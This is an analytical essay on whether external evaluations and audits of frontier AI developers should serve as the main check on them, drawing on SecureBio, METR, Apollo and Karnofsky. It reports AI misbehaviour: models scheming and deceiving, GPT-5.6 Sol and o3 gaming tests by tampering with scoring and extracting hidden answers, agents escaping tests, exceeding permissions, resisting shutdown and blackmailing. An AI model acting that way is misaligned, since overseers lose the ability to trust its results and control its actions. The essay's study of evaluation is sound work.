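# Whether imperfect external evaluations and audits should be kept as the main check on frontier AI developers

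## What external evaluations and audits are, and what it means to rely on them

External evaluations and audits are examinations of artificial intelligence systems, and of the companies that build them, by people who do not work for those companies. The frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few others that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts general-purpose systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the best in existence. Outsiders see little of how these companies build and guard their models but bear much of the risk if something goes wrong. A small group of organisations therefore tests the models, often before release, and has recently begun to review the companies as well. They work mostly on terms that the developers agree to.

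### Who does the checking

Nonprofits do much of the technical work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how much a model can do without a person steering it. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides its actions from the people in charge of it, and Transluce builds tools for inspecting how models behave. These groups are much smaller than the companies they test. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Its funding has grown, however. Donors committed about $71 million to it over six months of 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units companies use to meter model use.

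Governments run testing institutes too. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Neither can order a developer to hand over a model. Even so, Brundage and colleagues credit the institutes' tests with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. In August 2026 the White House settled a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It had still not published the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

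The American institute gets $10 million a year, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its assessments, if the second-hand account in Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* is right. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A government tester may therefore be independent of the developers but still face political pressure.

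Some external evaluators are commercial firms. The consultancy Accenture is supplying evaluators to work inside Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Vals AI, a startup, builds tests of how models perform in particular industries. In early 2025 the American institute named the data company Scale AI as its first independent evaluator, and Scale AI advertised that developers could take its tests and then choose whether to share the results with the government.

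External evaluations and audits of frontier AI are recent. METR's list of evaluations begins on 17 March 2023, with GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also dates the company's support for outside tests to GPT-4. In 2024 many developers promised, at a summit in Seoul, to support third-party testing. That November nine countries and the European Union formed a network of government institutes, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Yet that autumn the researcher Rumman Chowdhury still described standard practice as one in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", in a talk that Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises.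 Evaluators then began to examine companies as well as models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the AI agents that they use internally. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, explained the shift in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026): "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". In September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped their tests and broken into other companies' systems, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes an external auditor.

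### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues draw a useful distinction between evaluation, verification and auditing, terms that people often use interchangeably. An evaluation measures or analyses some property of a model or of the organisation that runs it, such as how many virology questions the model can answer or how often it refuses dangerous requests. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, for example by checking a developer's records against the amount of computing power it says it used to train a model. An audit is a structured examination that combines the two. The auditor uses non-public information to verify the developer's claims and to judge its systems and practices against a stated standard.

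METR's October 2025 review was largely verification. Anthropic had written a report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. According to METR (2025), Anthropic then gave it an unredacted internal critique of that report, raw samples from earlier tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR expected its assessment to depend on.

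Audits in the full sense hardly exist yet in AI. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for them and place the best current practice on the lowest. One difficulty is that an auditor needs a standard that someone has already written down. An evaluator can just report that a model scored 52% on a test, but an auditor has to judge whether the developer's handling of such a model is good enough.

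### One evaluation, from contract to report

In April 2026, SecureBio (2026), a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. The case is fairly ordinary but unusually well documented.

An evaluation of this kind starts with a contract. OpenAI has published illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, though SecureBio's terms may differ. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI offers all of them payment, which some decline, and never makes it depend on the results. Testers may publish research from the work only after OpenAI reviews it and approves it in writing. OpenAI says it does this review to protect confidentiality and factual accuracy. Confidential information includes unreleased models and their outputs, the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement.

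SecureBio then had access to two checkpoints from 2 to 9 April. Checkpoints are saved versions of a model from particular points in its training. OpenAI switched off the filter that normally blocks hazardous biology questions before the model can respond. With the filter on, SecureBio would have learned only about the filter from a blocked question, not about what the model knew. Switching it off was part of elicitation, the evaluators' term for trying to bring out a model's full ability.

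Several evaluation groups have adopted a common standard, AEF-1, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five days to test its Astra model, but SecureBio got only four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

SecureBio then ran its tests on GPT-5.5. Most of the numerical results come from questions with known answers. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, the later checkpoint scored 52.0%, higher than any model SecureBio had previously tested. It also outperformed every human expert who had taken the test, though experts often answer only some of the questions. SecureBio also gave the model longer tasks that required software tools. In one group, on protein design, the model refused so often that SecureBio could not draw a firm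 conclusion from the few remaining results. Three biologists with doctorates also spent a total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the checkpoints. They found that the model usually steered away from dangerous requests, but what it offered instead sometimes still contained useful parts of the answer.

SecureBio concluded that the model's potential for helping experts with sophisticated planning was "a critical biosecurity consideration". It also said that it had not systematically tried jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its refusals, so it could not tell how the safeguards would hold up against a determined user.

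Publication is the last step. Under SecureBio's principles for all its assessments, the developer sees the report in advance and can identify confidential business information to be removed from the public version, but it cannot have results removed for looking bad. SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that its findings are not taken out of context. These principles are hard to reconcile with a contract under which OpenAI must approve any publication in writing. If SecureBio signed that clause, its rule against hiding bad results depends on OpenAI choosing to respect it.

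### Validity and independence

Validity is the degree to which a result supports the conclusion drawn from it. For example, SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark consists of 542 prompts, some of which a model should refuse and some of which it should answer. In SecureBio's report, GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the dangerous prompts than its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 was tested with its filters on and GPT-5.5 with its filters off. GPT-5.5's score was accurate but had no bearing on how the finished product would behave, so it couldn't support the conclusion that OpenAI was about to release a less safe product. SecureBio drew no conclusion from it. SecureBio ran the same benchmark on the next model after a limited release. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 66% on high-risk prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models.

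Validity can fail in less visible ways. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the test setting. Evaluators also worry that a model may recognise it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better than usual. One modest remedy, in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is for evaluators to explain why they built a test and which contexts its results apply to.

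Independence is an evaluator's freedom from the developer's influence over its money, staff, access, methods and publications. The classic example of an auditor without it is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). Andersen's accountants may have been competent, but the firm was not independent of its client. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

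A check can be valid without being independent. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its staff retrained it to be as dangerous as they could make it, to learn the worst that a malicious user could do with it. Few outsiders have the equipment for that, and OpenAI brought in external experts only to criticise the method and the results. This was plausibly the most valid test anyone could have run, but it wasn't independent, because the company running it wanted to release the model.

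METR tested several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 with no company involvement, so no developer could pressure it. A score would still have misled readers just as badly as one that a developer had distorted if the model had already seen the test questions in its training data, or if METR had given the model poor tools. Nobody has shown that either happened.

### Keeping a check and relying on it

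Whether to keep external evaluations and whether to make them the main check are separate questions with different answers, though they are often confused. Evaluations are worth keeping, even if they are patchy, if they find real problems at a tolerable cost and don't create unearned confidence. Whether they should be the main check depends on what happens when they miss something, because the main check is the mechanism the public chiefly relies on to learn of a developer's failures and have them corrected. That is a much harder role, which requires evaluators who catch most of the serious failures, who can report them over the developer's objection, and whose findings somebody has to act on. A tester who gets a week's access and needs the developer's written approval to publish may well be worth having but unfit to serve as the main check.

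Brundage and colleagues want far more auditing than exists now, but they describe it as a complement to internal safety work and regulation, not a replacement for either. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sees a more modest role for third-party assessments. It describes them as a way to confirm a developer's claims, bring in an independent method and supplement the developer's expertise, "where appropriate".

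In the United States, though, external evaluation has moved towards being the main check on developers, largely because the federal government has introduced few other checks. The companies that signed the voluntary White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Other mechanisms could carry some of the weight:

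- A regulator with legal powers can set rules, demand documents and punish a company that refuses.
- Courts can force a company to produce evidence once somebody brings a case, and legislators and prosecutors can open inquiries of their own, which the law firm behind WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) told companies to prepare for.
- A company's board can overrule its executives, and the accord's signatories aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.
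- Insiders see things that no visitor will, at some risk to themselves: OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn of 2026, and two of them told the public that they believed the cause was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.
- Journalists can publish what officials and companies would rather keep quiet, as the Associated Press did with the troubles of the American institute.

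### Four questions to ask of any check

How well a check worked in a given case depends on the answers to four questions. Some of these are hard to answer, as SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 shows.

1. Did the checkers find something true? SecureBio did, as far as anyone can tell: a record score in virology, and refusals that gave away part of the answer.
2. Could outsiders verify it? Only partly. SecureBio published its scores and described its methods, but it keeps some questions private, and nobody can repeat the work on the unfiltered checkpoints unless OpenAI allows it.
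3. Were the checkers free to say it? They published a report under their own name, unflattering parts included. Whether they could have done so against OpenAI's wishes depends on the contract.
4. Did a decision change? An evaluator's report can seldom settle this, because the answer turns on what the developer would have done without the test. In this case only OpenAI is in a position to know.

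## The argument for ending external evaluations and the argument for keeping them

Some of the people most worried about AI would like external evaluations to stop. Gabriel Alfour made this case in an early 2026 essay, *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, aimed mainly at METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AISI. He thinks evaluations deserve no further money or attention, and he considers it plausible that they should end altogether. Alfour advises ControlAI, a nonprofit he helped found, according to ControlAI's *Gabriel Alfour*. Elsewhere, he describes its goal as an international prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He has a stake in the debate because he openly suggests that donors fund ControlAI instead of evaluations.

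His case has three premises: evaluations help only where the law forces somebody to act on the results, they move the burden of proof from the companies to the public, and the evaluators depend on the companies they test. The first premise, if true, makes evaluations useless for now. He needs the other two to show that evaluations do harm. Readers of LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, disputed all three.

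### Evaluations with no law behind them

Apollo once published an account of how its work was supposed to reduce risk. Its first two assumptions were that regulations would require independent external audits and that they would require action after a worrying result. Alfour starts by objecting that no such regulation exists. He concludes that evaluators' work is worth little until somebody else makes it illegal to build or release dangerous systems, and he accuses evaluators of drawing people and money away from that effort.

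One commenter replied that regulations do exist, listing the EU's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53, a Texas statute and South Korea's framework act. Another added that the code of practice under the EU act calls for external evaluations. These replies show that it is wrong to say there is no regulation, but they bear mostly on Apollo's first assumption. A law can require a developer to publish a safety plan or let outsiders test a model without specifying what happens if the model does badly. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on early safety policies for developers and now works at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he didn't think legislators had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions. A narrower version of Alfour's premise therefore still holds, which is that some laws now call for testing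 but seldom require anyone to act on a bad result.

Other commenters thought he had the order backwards. A law is hard to pass if nobody knows how to carry it out. If evaluators with working methods already exist, the law only has to require what companies now do voluntarily. The alternative is to create an agency with broad powers and let it work out the details later, which takes more political will and may produce a slow bureaucracy that achieves little.

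This reply is better, but it makes the value of evaluations depend on a law being passed and on evaluators having methods that the law could use. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, doubted the second condition around the time OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, he points out that people interpret the same result in opposite ways. Suppose a model schemes against its operators after a tester gives it a prompt that encourages scheming. People who were already worried see a dangerous ability, while everyone else sees a model doing what the prompt encouraged. Legislators would have trouble writing a threshold that both groups accept.

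Alfour's own practice also counts against his first premise. He says that ControlAI lobbies politicians using a report by the research group Palisade on models that resist being shut down, and Anthropic's finding that models sometimes resort to blackmail. No law required anyone to act on either result. He does say that warnings from leading scientists are more useful to ControlAI than technical results stripped of context. That may be right, but it doesn't make the technical results worthless.

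### The record of releases held back

Alfour also says that, as far as he knows, no external evaluation has ever forced a company to do anything. He believes "there never was a model blocked, postponed or constrained before deployment".

The claim is probably wrong when put that broadly. The pre-release fixes that Brundage and colleagues credit to government testing were mild constraints. In 2025, Apollo went further and advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 after finding that it schemed and deceived at high rates, according to Anthropic's system card, the technical document released with the model. Anthropic released a later version. Developers seldom ship early versions anyway, so it is hard to tell whether Apollo's advice delayed anything.

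In the clearest cases of a developer acting on test results, the developer relied on its own judgement. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, because it no longer thought it could argue convincingly that its models posed a low risk without them. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). These tests led to a release being held back, which Alfour says external evaluations have never achieved. But OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself, so the case shows that testing can stop a release when the developer is willing to stop.

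A narrower version of Alfour's claim holds up better. There seems to be no public case in which an outside evaluator's findings forced a developer to withhold a finished model it wanted to release. But the public record is a poor guide. METR's chief executive once told an interviewer, in a passage Alfour quotes, that METR had done its early work under non-disclosure agreements and had no formal authorisation to alert anyone. A tester's private warning could have delayed a release by two weeks without the public finding out. So there is good reason to think outside evaluators lack the power to stop a release, but much less to think their findings change nothing.

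### The burden of proof

In 2023 leading AI researchers warned that AI could cause human extinction. They disagree about most other things, including how likely this is, when it might happen and how to prevent it. Alfour thinks that when experts are this divided about a danger this large, developers should have to prove beyond doubt that their research won't kill everyone. He says evaluators start from the opposite position, that a company may carry on until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous. Evaluators also cannot supply the proof of safety he wants. AISI itself says that its tests are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to designate any system as safe.

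A commenter replied that the burden of proof was already on the public before there were any evaluators. In common-law countries people may generally do what no law forbids, so anyone who wants AI regulated has to persuade legislators. The commenter compared this with the case of American drug companies, which did not have to prove both safety and efficacy until 1962, after decades of weaker rules and a public outcry over one disaster.

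The reply is right about where the burden of proof came from, but ending evaluations wouldn't move it back to the companies either. The public would still have to prove the same thing, with less evidence.

Alfour has a stronger point about how much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are partly meant to stop its models from helping novices make chemical and biological weapons. More than nine months after the company introduced them, and after a well-resourced randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He uses the term "grey zone" for cases where a developer can't show that a risk is low but can't show that it is high either, and he expects to be in it for a long time. More testing may not settle what to do with a model in that zone. A developer that has to show safety must hold the model back or release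 it with strong protections, but it can release the model without them if the public has to show danger.

Both sides partly accept Alfour's third premise, that evaluators depend on developers. Developers control access to their models, and Alfour reports that insiders told him they could not criticise a developer publicly without losing access. He also lists staff who have moved between evaluators and developers. Some commenters thought these staff ties proved little, because expertise is scarce and it is fairer to judge evaluators by their decisions. Others thought evaluators and developers belong to one social circle and share the same assumptions. These concerns give little support to ending evaluations altogether. One commenter who shared Alfour's worry wanted a competent evaluation firm with no connection to that circle, and another would have given METR's and Apollo's money to Palisade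 or a similar group.

### Some evidence or none

David Manheim criticizes the quality of evaluations nearly as harshly as Alfour criticizes their politics. He is head of methodology at AI Evaluation Consensus, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, he lists many ways a score can mislead. Two evaluators can test what they think is the same model and get different results because the version, the prompt or the surrounding software differed, or because a model's answers vary from run to run. The training data for newer models often includes the test questions, and sometimes the answers. A comparison with "human level" means little unless the reader knows whether the humans were experts or undergraduates, and how long they had.

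Manheim still thinks that ignoring evaluations is as bad a mistake as trusting them. People who predicted that AI would never manage some task, and people who predicted that superhuman AI would exist by now, have been able to overlook the tests that proved them wrong. Policymakers have to decide something anyway, and Manheim says the alternative to imperfect evaluations is very often policy made without evidence. Even a bad evaluation gives some information, and the first data point is the most valuable.

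He attaches conditions to this. Readers need to know exactly what the evaluators did and which version of the model they tested. Readers also need context, such as how the result compares with those of earlier models and whether the test is valid. And the result has to be able to change what somebody does, because information that changes nobody's actions is "in a formal sense valueless".

In decision theory, the value of a piece of information is the expected outcome of the best choice a person can make with it, minus the expected outcome of the best choice without it. If OpenAI would have released GPT-5.5 whatever SecureBio found, then SecureBio's report had no value for that decision, however accurate it was. It could still have value for a different decision, such as how much a government should spend on preparing for an engineered virus.

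Manheim and Alfour both think that evaluations matter only if somebody acts on them, so they are closer on this point than their titles suggest. Alfour thinks this requires a law. Manheim thinks a company's internal policies can also serve this purpose, and that both policies and laws are slowly improving.

By the formal definition, free information can never have negative value, because a person who gets nothing from it can make the same choice as before. But this assumes a single decision-maker who understands the result. A weak test can have negative value if people mistake it for a strong one and become less careful.

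### When a pass makes things worse

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose developers build 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. A test catches 60% of the dangerous models, so it flags six and passes four. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 90 safe models, so nine fail and 81 pass. Of the 85 models that pass, four are dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 4.7%. If the test catches only 20% of the dangerous models, eight of them pass along with the 81 safe ones, and the chance falls only to about 9%.

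Both tests provide some evidence, as Manheim would expect. In this example, developers can also take a precaution, such as close monitoring after release, that halves the harm from any dangerous model. Each dangerous model causes 1 unit of harm without the precaution and 0.5 with it. With no test, developers release all ten dangerous models with the precaution, and the total harm is 5. A test's effect on that total depends on how developers respond to the test.

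| | Flagged models withheld, precaution kept after a pass | Flagged models withheld, precaution dropped after a pass | Flagged models released with the precaution, precaution dropped after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Test catches 60% | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Test catches 20% | 4 | 8 | 9 |

Even the poor test helps if developers keep the precaution. If they drop it after a pass, the test has to catch more than half of the dangerous models to do net good, because it must prevent more harm than the precaution would have. If the precaution would have prevented 90% of the harm, the test would have to catch more than 90% of the dangerous models. The poor test in the middle column would still do net good if fewer than a quarter of developers dropped the precaution.

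The last column quantifies Alfour's first premise. In this case, developers treat a pass as permission to relax, but they still release flagged models, with the precaution. Even the better test then leads to more harm than having no test, and a perfect test would lead to the same harm as having none.

The developer with the poor test mistook sound evidence for a clearance, since a fall in risk from 10% to 9% hardly justifies dropping a precaution that halves the harm. Evaluators could reduce this kind of error by publishing their test's catch rate, but to measure it they would need a set of models they already knew to be dangerous. In practice, they can say what they didn't test, as SecureBio did with jailbreaking. False alarms are also a problem, because nine of the 15 models that the better test flags are safe, which gives any developer with a flagged model a reasonable argument for ignoring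 the flag.

External evaluations may also lead legislators or the public to relax. One commenter on Alfour's essay worried about telling someone unfamiliar with AI that a particular model can't yet cause a particular catastrophe. Even if it is true, the statement may leave that person less worried about AI than they should be.

Leicht regards evaluations as a cornerstone of AI policy, but he thinks that when a model is released as usual after alarming results, people learn to ignore such results. He argues that evaluators should demand that the developer stop if the results show serious danger now. If the results only show where the technology is heading, the dramatic coverage is overblown and people will discount the next warning. He expected sceptics to argue that evaluators had warned about o1 and nothing had happened. He proposes that each round of testing end with a plain recommendation,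 anywhere from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", perhaps from a neutral body instead of the evaluator. Apollo's advice on the early version of Claude Opus 4 came close to such a recommendation.

### Imperfect risk management, and how it fared

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gave a further reason to accept crude methods, which is that good ones may take decades. The operators of a nuclear power plant can quantify a limited set of accidents, those that damage the reactor core, and a drug regulator can look for effects on health indicators chosen in advance. But anyone assessing whether AI could help to produce a biological weapon has to ask which steps it would help with, which people it would help and by how much, all about systems that didn't yet exist when Karnofsky wrote. Some people concluded that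 AI development should wait until the field could answer such questions, and others that regulation should wait. Karnofsky thought both options looked less appealing given how long the wait could be.

He proposed that companies develop risk management the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, seeing what goes wrong and revising it. His main example was the if-then commitment, a developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches some dangerous level of ability. He admitted that early commitments would be vague and poorly justified. He suggested that critics should complain less about the lack of rigour and instead ask how often companies revised their frameworks and whether they resolved the open questions. These frameworks rest largely on a developer's own assessments, so they are only indirect evidence about external evaluations, but they do show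 what happens when a company promises in advance to act on a result.

Fourteen months later Karnofsky reported how it had gone at Anthropic, where he had led the rewrite of the company's policy. He counted one partial success. The policy had pushed Anthropic to make its models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons, which took cooperation between many departments with other priorities. He believed Anthropic wouldn't have achieved this without something like the policy, though he was unsure the result justified the effort. He called the policy's effect on security mixed, because staff concentrated on protecting the model's weights (the files that make up the model) and may have neglected more ordinary weaknesses.

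The next level of safeguards went badly. People understood Anthropic's old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once models crossed certain thresholds. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing development or restricting the company so severely that it amounted to a pause. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He didn't think the company had actually made unreasonable calls, but Anthropic is his employer.

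In February 2026, Anthropic removed the implied promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, disliked the change at first but came to support it, mainly because they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise that the company wouldn't have kept. They welcomed the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic is to publish every three to six months and which also cover some models used only internally. But the policy requires outside review of a report only if the model has very high capabilities and Anthropic judges that it has redacted the report significantly, so in most cases Anthropic still assesses itself. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a matter of trust and asked how far the company had broken its promises. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as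 an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

The approach did well on one part of Karnofsky's own 2024 test, the pace of revision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a first version in September 2023 and later ones in October 2024, March 2025, May 2025 and February 2026. The open questions have been harder to resolve, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) was still listing them in February 2026. The 2024 test also didn't account for a company revising its policy often and making it looser. When Anthropic dropped the pause, no outsider had the power to stop it.

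Karnofsky's account also complicates the remedy shared by Alfour, Manheim and Leicht of attaching consequences to results. At Anthropic, the prospect of severe consequences put pressure on the people judging the results. Outside evaluators don't lose revenue when a developer pauses, which is a reason to have them make the judgement, but a weaker one if the developer can cut off their access afterwards.

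### Whether evaluations crowd out regulation

Alfour's most serious charge is that evaluations have kept the public from getting better laws by absorbing talent, money and political attention. He had already complained in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) that AI policy organisations worry about respectability when most politicians have never heard of the risk of extinction. If he is right, the dropped precautions in the worked example should include laws that were never passed, and the loss of those laws could outweigh everything the tests catch.

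He offers no measurement of this effect. A commenter replied that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting laws passed, adding "as far as I'm aware", but also offered no measurement. There appears to be no study aimed at settling the question.

The closest evidence comes from developers' safety frameworks. After Anthropic published the first one, 11 other companies adopted similar ones, and Williams and Freund say these frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Karnofsky agrees that requiring such policies is a substantial part of the most promising legislation. In his experience, it is much easier for a law to require what companies already do than something none of them does yet.

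This gives some support to the commenters who expected voluntary practice to turn into law. It also fits Alfour's story, because legislators who copy what companies already do may feel that they have dealt with the matter. Karnofsky thinks stronger laws are lacking because there was far less political will to slow AI down than he and others had hoped. If he is right, there was little support for stronger laws that evaluations could have weakened. Telling these accounts apart would require finding legislators who were ready to vote for a stronger law but settled for testing. Alfour doesn't name any, and his critics don't name a law that would have failed without the evaluators.

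## Testing finished models before release

A law or company policy can attach consequences to a test result only if people can tell what the result means. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not get a dependable figure for how long a software task the model could handle, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

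### What a time horizon measures

The ability in question was Sol's 50% time horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines this as the length of task that a model can complete on its own half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. A model with an 11-hour horizon therefore has even odds of completing a job that would take a professional 11 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this doesn't mean the model can run for 11 hours.

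METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. The chance of success on a task is roughly 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The longest tasks strongly influence a strong model's horizon, and there are few of them. The suite METR used for Sol has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). To use invented numbers, suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. The curve through those two points gives a horizon of about 8.5 hours. If the evaluators then accept some doubtful attempts, and the success rate on the 16-hour tasks rises to 60%, the horizon rises to about 50 hours. In a set of 31 long tasks, 20 percentage points is about six tasks.

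### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps. It also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier pilot on internal AI agents.

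Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its standard harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted concealed source code that set out the expected answer.

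| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure is reasonable if the aim is to credit only the skill a model has shown, but Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, so the score may be too low. Counting it as success credits Sol with programming work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

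METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement did little to support it. METR relied on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI, the company being evaluated, had shared those scores, and a trend is least useful for judging a model that departs from it.

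### What OpenAI could have blocked

Like OpenAI's other outside testers, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed the company's approval to publish. METR had worked under the same terms when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and it thinks such pre-publication reviews are reasonable.

In Sol's case, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material but not interfere with the conclusions about risk. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It was also free to publish anything based only on information that had since become public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

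The post describes a model that cheated at a record rate and concealed its misbehaviour, and the publication of such unflattering findings suggests that OpenAI respected the understanding. But published posts are a poor guide to how OpenAI would treat a worse finding, because they would never include any conclusion OpenAI had blocked. METR also doesn't report that OpenAI changed anything about the release because of the results.

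### The test of o3 in 2025

Fourteen months earlier, METR had tested o3, a reasoning model whose system card OpenAI (2025) published on 16 April 2025. The main limitation then was the amount of effort put into testing. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said that it had done the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent harnesses, and that it expected more elicitation to produce higher scores. TechCrunch later clarified that METR hadn't meant that it had less time than for o1, OpenAI's previous big reasoning model, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*.

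METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3, not the version OpenAI released, and saw some of the company's internal results. OpenAI says the work took 15 days. METR estimated a time horizon of about an hour and a half, counting cheating as failure. The model cheated in about 1% of attempts, but far more often on some tasks. One task asked it to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip, and in 5 of 24 runs it successfully tampered with the scoring. In some of these runs, it replaced the timing functions so that they would record an impossibly fast result.

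METR found some of these cases by picking out runs with unusually high scores and reading them by hand, as *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes. This works well when cheating produces an absurdly high score, but less well when it produces a merely good one. METR had seen similar behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in o1, and it believed the problem was not confined to one developer. The Sol result bears this out. Correcting for cheating changed o3's score only slightly, but by June 2026 cheating could change a model's score by a factor of more than 20.

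After testing o3, METR said that testing capabilities before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself" (quoted in TechCrunch). METR still tests models before release, most recently Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, according to its list of evaluations.

### How to judge a test's validity

Whether a score supports a conclusion depends partly on whether the tasks resemble the danger. METR's suite consists of software and research tasks. Long programming jobs are a fair stand-in for automated AI research but a poor one for helping somebody grow a virus. The 50% success rate is also a choice, and the right rate depends on the danger. A company that gives a model a job wants it to succeed nearly every time. An attacker who can retry can succeed with a much lower rate, because a model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts has an 88% chance of at least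 one success in 20.

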